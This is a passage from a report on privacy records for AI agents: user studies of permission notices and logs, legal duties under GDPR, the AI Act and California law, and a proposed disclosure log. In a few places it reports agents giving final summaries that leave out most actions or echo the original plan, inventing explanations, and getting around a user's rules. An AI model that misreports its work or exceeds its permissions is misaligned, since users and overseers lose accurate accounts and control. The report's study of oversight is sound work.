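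Afterwards, 37% planned to change a setting, 37% planned to come back to review or delete entries, and 26% planned to use Google differently. The breach studies suggest that fewer people would follow through. One participant who didn't plan to return said, "I have better things to do with my time", and another expected to forget.

Apple's App Privacy Report is closer to an agent's log. It lists which apps on an iPhone have used data such as location or contacts over the past seven days, and which internet domains they have connected to. Users have to turn it on. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Big Step Forward?*, discussed it with 12 iPhone users at a Chinese university. None had heard of it, though one had turned it on by accident and had never looked at it.

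After trying the report for a few minutes, all 12 participants said it was helpful and that they would use it in future. But most couldn't fully understand it, because they didn't recognise the domain names and it didn't explain why an app had used their data. One participant could guess why a map needs location, but not why a flashlight would. Even a single app can use the same data for different purposes. The researchers traced two location requests in a weather app and found that one probably served the forecast and the other probably served advertising. A log of the file paths and web addresses an agent used would be just as hard to interpret if it didn't give the reasons.

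Twelve students are too few to show how many iPhone owners know about the report, but *PrivacyAssist* (2026), which tested a tool that warns Android users about apps, also found a gap between concern and checking. In that study, 44.2% of participants said they were concerned about the collection of sensitive data, but only 19.2% regularly checked app permissions. After trying the tool, 73.1% said they would cancel an installation if it warned them. People who never look for a record may still respond to a message they are shown.

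### Messages that led people to change their settings

The best evidence for this comes from *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!* (Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues, 2015), which followed 23 people on their own Android phones for 22 days. In the first week, software only recorded what the apps did. In the second, participants could use a permission manager to block an app's access to their location, contacts and other data. During the last eight days, they were also meant to get a daily full-screen message about how often apps had accessed one type of data.

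The permission manager was popular at first, but interest faded quickly. Twenty-two people opened it in the second week, and 15 of them blocked a total of 272 permissions. On the tenth day of the study, 39% of participants opened it, and within a few days the daily share had fallen below 10%.

Twenty-one of the 23 people reviewed their permissions in response to at least one message, and 14 blocked at least one permission within ten minutes of opening the settings from a message. Together, these 14 blocked 95 permissions this way, even though many of them had already gone through their settings the week before.

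Three features probably helped:

- **A concrete count.** One message reported that apps had shared the user's location 5,398 times in 14 days. All eight people the researchers interviewed said the count was what caught their attention, and people were more likely to open their settings when the number was higher.
- **A named recipient.** Each message named three apps. In nine of the 17 cases where a message led directly to a block, the person restricted at least one of the apps it named.
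- **An available action.** A button opened the permission manager directly, so nobody had to search for the right setting.

The researchers didn't test messages without these features, so the study can't show how much each one contributed. The breach notices often lacked the third feature. Changing a password means finding the site, logging in and thinking of a new one, whereas these participants could block an app with a few taps.

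Most individual messages still changed nothing. Of the 125 messages participants got, they opened their settings in response to 42%, chose to keep sharing after 25% and ignored 33%. Seventeen messages, or about 14%, led directly to a block. Some messages changed nothing because people were happy with what their apps were doing, and others because they came at a bad time. One message covered a running app in the middle of a run, and the confused runner dismissed it. Another participant always got the messages at work and chose "keep sharing" just to close one.

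People also opened their settings less often after the second message about a type of data (11 of 41) than after the first (23 of 41). They may have got used to the messages. The second message also counted only four days of accesses, while the first counted at least two weeks, so its smaller numbers may have been less alarming. The study was too short to show whether people would keep responding for months. Norman Sadeh, one of the researchers, warned in *Study Shows People Act To Protect Privacy* (Spice, 2015) that such messages aren't a "silver bullet", because even a diligent user would struggle with so many choices.

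Showing users a large count also works better for phone apps than for agents. An app may check someone's location thousands of times, but an agent can do harm by sending a passport number to the wrong company once, and a notice of "1 disclosure" would probably not alarm the user. An agent's message should therefore start with what it sent and to whom, and use counts for repeated access, such as the number of emails it opened.

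### Reading an agent's history

Agents leave long histories. The 28 runs produced for *Atlas* (2026), a tool for reviewing research agents, lasted 84 minutes on average and contained about 170 items each, many of them retrieved papers. *HANSEL* (2026), a paper on checking the work of web agents, points out that full logs include every abandoned search and failed step, so users can't tell what to focus on. Most tools for reading these logs are made for developers.

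Many users will therefore read only the message the agent writes when it finishes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such messages with the software's logs in thousands of real coding sessions. The final message referred to only about one action in eleven. A language model that tried to reconstruct the types of action from the message alone recovered about a fifth of the log.

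A summary has to leave things out, but the method makes the omissions look larger than they are because each statement could match only one action. "I read your emails from March" would count as covering a single email. That statement is still too broad for privacy purposes, because the traveller would want to know whether those emails included a letter from the hospital.

When an agent had departed from its original plan, its messages also tended to resemble that plan more closely. An agent that planned to search only for hotel confirmations but read the whole inbox might therefore report something close to the plan. The study covered only coding agents, so it can't show how often a travel-booking agent would do this. But this finding, like Muse's invented explanation, is a reason to generate a privacy summary from the log.

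Better displays can help people who do read the records. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about what an agent had done, and their accuracy rose from 80% with an existing dashboard to 93% with a new one. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned finished runs into diagrams of the steps. Twenty regular users of agents understood the runs better and found more errors with the diagrams, mainly when they compared several kinds of evidence. A clearer display can also make people too confident. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite research by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which an interface for finding agents' errors raised people's confidence more than their accuracy.

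In all these tests, the researchers asked people to review a run. The results show how well people can read a history when assigned to do so for half an hour, but not how often they would open one after booking a holiday. The tests also asked people to find errors and answer factual questions about the work, so it is still unknown whether they would spot an unwanted disclosure.

### What a next-day summary can still repair

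Suppose the traveller's agent books the weekend away, and a summary arrives the next morning. It lists some things the traveller didn't expect, including that the agent gave their passport number to a hotel comparison site that didn't need it.

| What the summary reports | What the traveller can do | What the traveller can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| The agent still has access to the inbox | Withdraw the permission | The agent has already read some emails |
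| The provider kept a copy of the passport scan | Ask for its deletion | Anything the provider did with it overnight |
| A shop saved the card number | Remove the card, or have the bank replace it | Very little, once the old number stops working |
| The agent signed up for a newsletter | Unsubscribe | The sender has the email address |
| The comparison site has the passport number | Ask for its deletion and watch for misuse | The site has seen the number and may have passed it on |

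The inbox permission is the easiest to fix and the most like the settings in Almuhimedi and colleagues' study. Withdrawing it protects every email that arrives from now on, though it doesn't undo yesterday's access. The retained copy is a little harder to fix because the traveller has to trust the provider to delete it.

A disclosure is also easier to repair if the traveller can replace the data. Changing a password or card number makes the leaked copy useless. A home address or a diagnosis stays true whatever the traveller does. A passport number is in between, since the traveller could apply for a new passport, but few people would pay for one because of one comparison site. If the site cooperates, deletion lowers the risk of a later leak, but the traveller can't check whether someone has already copied the number.

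The earlier calculation valued a later notice about passport details at 27 seconds, assuming that half of users would read it and could reverse half the harm. That value falls to about 18 seconds if only 34% of users act on the notice, which is the share who reported changing a breached password. It falls to about 7 seconds if 13% act, which is the share who actually changed one within three months. A button that sends the deletion request would probably raise these rates. The agent could also send the request itself and follow up to get a reply. Xu and Li found some interest in this, as the three tools their participants liked best all gave the AI partial or full autonomy.

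A summary can also help on the next trip. The traveller could set a rule that the agent must never give a passport number to a comparison site, and such a rule is easier to write after seeing a real case.

### Why keep a record that few people read?

Three months later, someone phones the traveller, quotes the passport number and pretends to be from the airline. The traveller wants to know who had the number. A dated entry for each disclosure would narrow the possible sources to the airline and the comparison site, and the traveller could attach the entry to a complaint. The PrivWeb interviewee who expected to overlook a later notice still wanted one for a similar reason.

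Memory is a poor substitute for reading a record. Farke and colleagues showed people entries from their own Google history, and 92% remembered a recent search, but only 53% remembered a search from 18 months earlier and 42% remembered map activity of the same age. The researchers think people remembered map entries less well because Google had created some of them when the person wasn't actively using the service. An agent's actions are an extreme case of this, since the user may never have known about them.

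A record also takes up almost none of the user's attention until they need it. In the earlier test, this means c is close to zero, so a log can be worth keeping even if only one user in a thousand ever opens it. A bank or a regulator could also consult it, and an expert who finds a fault in one person's log may uncover a problem that affects everyone with the same agent. Individual complaints will probably stay rare. Mayer and colleagues found one complaint in 195 cases, though some people might complain more readily if they had proof.

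Users may need the record long after the event. Mayer and colleagues note that it can take years before anyone misuses leaked data, so a log that covered only the past seven days, like Apple's report, would not have helped the traveller. But a log that stores every email and document for years creates another collection for someone to steal. Leaving aside what the law requires operators to keep, an agent could record that it sent "passport number" to a particular site at a particular time, without storing the number. The user could then trace the disclosure, and a thief who stole the log would learn much less.

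## What the law requires before, during and after collection

Few legal duties apply at the moment an agent opens a file or fills in a form. Privacy laws mostly require companies to describe their practices at the start and to tell people about security breaches. Between those points, designers largely decide what to tell the user, unless a law requires consent. The table covers the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's AI Act and California's privacy laws.

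| Moment | GDPR | AI Act, high-risk systems only | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | A general notice, plus consent if no other legal basis applies | Instructions that explain oversight and logs | Notice at or before collection |
| During | Notice before the company uses data for a new purpose | Automatic logs, and a person who can stop the system | No notice for each access |
| After | Notice within a month if the data came from someone else, answers to requests, breach notices | Logs kept for at least six months | Answers to requests, breach notices |

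### Who is responsible for a private user's agent

The GDPR puts most duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The law firm Bristows explains that any analysis has to start by identifying the controller. The agent can't be the controller. According to a summary on Mondaq, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) stresses that agents have no legal personality, so organisations remain responsible.

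A traveller who has an agent book their own holiday has almost no duties under the GDPR, which exempts purely personal or household activity. The exemption doesn't cover companies that supply the tools, so the agent's provider still has to comply. The airline and the hotel are controllers of the data they receive. The traveller could lose the exemption if the agent published a friend's details. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice held that an earlier version of the exemption didn't cover putting other people's details on a public website.

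A travel company that runs the agent is normally the controller, and the firm supplying the model may be its processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf. A supplier that also uses the data to train its own models is a controller for that use. Iglesias reports in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* that Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, expects controllers to design and document the data flows. If a booking passes through several companies' agents, the controller would need to find out about recipients the traveller has never heard of.

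### Notice when a company collects data

When a company obtains personal data directly from someone, Article 13 of the GDPR requires it to give that person certain information at that time, including who the company is, why it wants the data, its legal basis, who will receive the data and how long it will keep it. European regulators' 2018 guidelines on transparency also apply Article 13 to data that a company gets by observing someone, for example with cameras or tracking software. That would seem to include an agent's screenshots of its user's activity.

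The company doesn't have to repeat information the user already has, so one privacy notice at sign-up can cover thousands of later accesses, as long as it describes them. If the company later wants to use the same emails for another purpose, such as advertising, it must tell the user first.

Article 14 covers data that comes from a source other than the person it describes. Suppose the traveller books for two and the agent gives the hotel a companion's passport details. The hotel must inform the companion within a reasonable period, and at most a month, or sooner if it contacts the companion or passes the details on before then. It needn't inform the companion if they already have the information, or if informing them would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. A provider whose agent reads messages from millions of its users' friends would probably rely on the exception for disproportionate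 effort. It would then have to protect those people in other ways, such as publishing the information.

The airline's own notice may appear on a booking page that only the agent opens. Article 13 doesn't specify whether showing a notice to someone's agent counts as informing that person. An agent could at least save a link to the notice with the booking.

California's main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), applies to larger businesses and to those that make much of their money from personal data. At or before the point of collection, they must give notice of the categories of data they collect, why they collect them, whether they sell or share the data, and how long they keep it. They can't collect categories they haven't listed. A link to this notice in the app can be enough, and users generally don't have to agree to the collection, but they can opt out of the sale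 or sharing of their data. As Kochar and colleagues note, California will require every browser to offer an opt-out signal from 2027.

### When consent has to come first

The GDPR requires a legal basis for every use of personal data, and consent is only one of six. A company can also use data that it needs to perform a contract with the person. The Court of Justice read this narrowly in a 2023 case against Meta, ruling that the use must be objectively indispensable to the contract. Sending an airline the passport number it needs to issue a ticket should meet that test. Reading a whole inbox to find the travel dates is harder to justify, because the traveller could type them in.

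Another basis is the company's legitimate interests, such as preventing fraud, if the person's own interests don't outweigh them.

Health data and other especially sensitive categories need an additional justification, which for a consumer agent will usually be explicit consent. This can apply even to a holiday booking, since a traveller who requests wheelchair assistance discloses something about their health.

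A separate EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires consent before a company reads information stored on someone's device, unless the access is strictly necessary for an online service the user has explicitly requested. A desktop agent that opens one passport scan to finish a booking probably qualifies for this exception, but one that reads every file in the folder to build a profile of its user doesn't.

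A company that relies on consent as its legal basis must get that consent before it uses the data. With a cloud agent, the company must get consent before the agent opens the file.

The law doesn't require many of the confirmations that are good design choices. If the contract covers sending the passport number, the traveller's "yes" is an instruction to the agent, and the provider can't treat it as consent to keep the passport scan for another purpose.

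### Why a click may not be valid consent

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A company must be able to prove that it got consent, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

Matt Robb lives in Canada, outside the GDPR, but "Allow Always" is a useful test of these conditions. Permission to send Marketplace messages may not be specific enough to cover giving a stranger a home address. It is also doubtful that Robb was informed, since he expected Muse to check again. A permission prompt that shows only a raw command has the same problem, because people can't give informed consent to a use of their data that the prompt doesn't mention.

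Silence isn't consent either. In *Planet49* (2019), the Court of Justice held that leaving a pre-ticked box ticked isn't valid consent. An agent that announces "Sending your details in 30 seconds unless you object" would therefore need a legal basis other than consent. Consent may also not be freely given if a provider refuses to book a hotel unless the user lets it train models on their emails, since the booking doesn't require that training.

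The European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines on consent recognise approval fatigue, which they call "click fatigue", and leave companies to solve it. The GDPR's preamble says that an electronic request must be clear, concise and not "unnecessarily disruptive" to the service. The law thus recognises the trade-off between control and interruption, but sets no limit on the number of prompts.

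A record of a click proves only that someone clicked. A company will find it harder to argue that each click was an informed choice if its own data shows that its users approve requests by habit, as many users of coding agents appear to do.

Even with valid consent, a company must limit itself to the data it needs for its purpose, a duty called data minimisation. Kochar and colleagues argue that routine click-to-consent overrides this duty in practice, partly because companies define their purposes broadly. A user also can't normally consent for friends whose messages are in the user's inbox.

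California's definition of consent is similar. It excludes acceptance of broad terms of use, as well as any agreement a company gets through dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into a choice.

### Notice after something goes wrong

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a security breach that leads, for example, to the loss or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. Under Article 33, the controller must report the breach to the regulator, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people affected without undue delay, but only if the risk to them is high. The controller must also keep an internal record of every breach, including those it doesn't have to report.

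These deadlines may change. The European Commission published the AI Act amendments on 19 November 2025 as part of a package, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Another part of the package proposed extending the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches. Since January 2026, California has required businesses to notify residents within 30 days of discovering a breach, with some exceptions.

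If hackers steal a provider's collection of passport scans, the provider clearly has to report it. The duty to report is less clear when the agent itself discloses data, for example by sending a traveller's passport number to a hotel comparison site. If the traveller had set a "never" rule and the agent got around it, there is a good argument that the disclosure was unauthorised. If a standing rule allowed it, there was probably no breach, so the provider wouldn't have to send a notice. A broad "allow" rule can therefore leave the user without a prompt beforehand or a legal right to a warning afterwards.

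The traveller can still ask what happened to their data, because Article 15 gives people a right to see their data and learn who received it, normally within a month. In 2023, the Court of Justice ruled in *Österreichische Post* that people can generally learn the recipients' actual identities, not just categories such as "travel companies". In *Pankki S*, a case about a bank's logs, it ruled that a customer could learn when and why staff had looked at their data, though not usually which employees had done so. A good log makes such requests easier to answer. But the traveller has to suspect something first, and a month is too long to wait if someone is already misusing the number.

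### Which agents count as high-risk

According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the AI Act has no separate category for agents. Its rules on logs and human oversight apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. These include safety components of certain regulated products, listed in Annex I, and systems for the uses listed in Annex III. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of Annex III uses. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk, but one built only to book holidays would not.

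General-purpose assistants are harder to classify because the same agent can book a hotel and rank job applicants. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would count a broadly marketed system as high-risk if its provider doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. Such guidelines aren't binding, but this reading could cover many consumer agents. The law firm Arthur Cox points out that human involvement doesn't affect classification under the draft, so adding approval prompts wouldn't change a system's high-risk status.

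None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. A system on the market before the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required any agent that interacts directly with people to let them know that it is an AI, unless this is obvious. In the EU, this duty would apply to an agent that told a buyer "Yep, I'm here!" from its user's account. The duty protects the buyer from being misled, but it doesn't require the agent to tell its user what data it has shared.

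### Logs for auditors and notices for users

Article 12 of the AI Act (European Commission online edition) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. The logs are meant to help identify risks and monitor how the system works. The article doesn't list informing the user as a purpose.

Article 19, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces on its website, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both articles make an exception where other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes or assists decisions about them. Keeping the logs doesn't fulfil this duty, and a deployer can tell a job applicant that an AI system is involved without showing them which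 files it read.

Someone using an agent privately isn't a deployer under the Act. If a holiday agent did count as high-risk, its provider would have to keep logs, but these articles wouldn't require anyone to show them to the traveller.

The GDPR's main record-keeping duty, Article 30, requires a company to describe its data processing in general terms, including its purposes, the categories of data and recipients and, where possible, deletion times. The record needn't list individual accesses, and the company must show it to the regulator on request but not to users. Few people look up records even when they can, so a user who needs to act quickly has to be sent a message.

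Article 14 requires that people be able to effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article doesn't require approval for each step. Its strictest rule, that two people must verify a result, covers only certain biometric identifications.

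Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that oversight of agents should happen mostly before and after the work. They imagine a research leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. Approving every reply would defeat the purpose of having the agent, so the leader sets rules and values in advance, including when the agent must stop and ask. Afterwards, the leader inspects the logs and improves the rules. Baum and colleagues think this arguably satisfies Article 14. But the approach depends on people writing suitable rules and answering well when the agent asks, and Yan's participants often approved overreach when asked.

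Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, are more critical of the Act. They find its oversight rules ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people, and argue that the Act doesn't adequately protect privacy when one agent moves between a person's work and private life. For example, an agent might use something from a medical email when writing to the user's employer, and a log would record this only after the employer had received it.

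### What regulators advise about approval

Regulators have begun to say more about approval in their guidance. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) is written for organisations and does not cover domestic use. It recommends checkpoints for human intervention, reversible actions and compulsory supervision of tools that could have a greater impact. The threats it lists include automation bias and shifting all responsibility onto the user or a human supervisor. A provider would be shifting responsibility in this way if it asked users to approve everything and then blamed them for clicking "yes".

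Under the guide's "rule of 2", as summarised by the law firm Linklaters, an agent shouldn't combine uncontrolled information, sensitive data and automatic action without a safeguard, such as human approval before the action. The traveller's agent combines all three, because it reads websites and emails written by strangers, has access to a passport scan and submits forms. Designers can use this rule to decide when the agent should ask the user. It needn't ask before comparing hotels without access to the passport, but it should ask before submitting a form that contains the passport number.

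The ICO's January 2026 report on agents, which Inside Privacy notes isn't formal guidance, warns that organisations may set purposes too broadly in order to allow open-ended tasks, and that agents may use more data than a task needs. A purpose such as "helping you with your life" would cover access to almost any data. The report also describes a system as poorly implemented if there is no way to monitor or stop it.

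Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in the same month. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's access to tools and data in advance and to define significant checkpoints that need human approval. It also warns that people tend to over-trust a system that has been reliable in the past.

### A log for the weekend booking

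None of these laws prescribes a log format for a holiday agent. A useful entry would let the traveller or an investigator see what data went where, and why the agent thought it was allowed to send it. Three entries for the weekend booking might look like this:

| Field | Number sent | Inbox searched | Request refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 March, 14:32:07 | 12 March, 14:05:40 | 12 March, 14:21:15 |
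| Data type | Passport number | 14 emails with travel dates | Passport number |
| Source | Passport scan in "Travel" folder | Inbox | None, as the agent didn't open the scan |
| Recipient | Airline | Agent's provider | Hotel comparison site |
| Purpose | Issue the ticket | Find the dates | Complete an optional field |
| Authorising rule or answer | User answered "yes" at 14:31:52 | Standing rule: inbox "allow" | Standing rule: never send to comparison sites |
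| Outcome | Airline accepted the form | Agent found the dates | Agent sent nothing |

When a cloud agent opens the passport scan, the log needs a separate entry, because that is when the provider receives the scan. The rule or answer that authorised the step is especially important in a dispute, because it shows whether the user answered a question, set a rule months earlier or had no say because software approved the step. A provider that relies on consent should also keep the wording of the prompt, since a "yes" alone doesn't show what the user agreed to.

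A fuller log would be better evidence but worse for privacy. If an agent saved a screenshot at each of the 19 steps in an average PrivWeb session, one session a day would produce nearly 7,000 screenshots a year. Some would show sensitive details, such as the user's passport number. The GDPR requires companies to be able to show that they comply with it, but it also requires them to collect only the data they need and keep it only as long as they need it.

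Recording categories instead of contents resolves much of this conflict. Article 12 of the AI Act generally requires a record of relevant events, not a copy of everything the system read. Other fields can still reveal a diagnosis, such as a file named "oncology letter" or a purpose recorded as "move the flight because of chemotherapy". The log could use a neutral file reference and a fixed list of purposes to avoid this.

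Hashing the passport number isn't a reliable alternative. A hash turns data into a code that can't be directly reversed, but a nine-digit number has only a billion possible values, so anyone who steals the log could hash them all on an ordinary computer and look for a match. A hash that also uses a secret key, stored separately, is much safer.

Providers can also restrict who sees the log. The traveller should see every entry, while support staff might see a session only after a complaint, and the system would record each time they open it. The measures in the AEPD's guide include traceability, strict retention periods and a selective no-log policy. Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *Spain Issues Comprehensive Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, call the guide the most detailed regulatory treatment of the subject.

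Different parts of the log can have different deletion dates. A provider might delete screenshots after a few days, once it no longer needs them to fix errors, and keep the short entries for six months or a year. Misuse can happen after that, so the provider could let the traveller download the entries before deleting them. The household exemption would normally cover the traveller's own copy, so they could keep it as long as they liked, and the provider wouldn't have to store years of every user's travel history.
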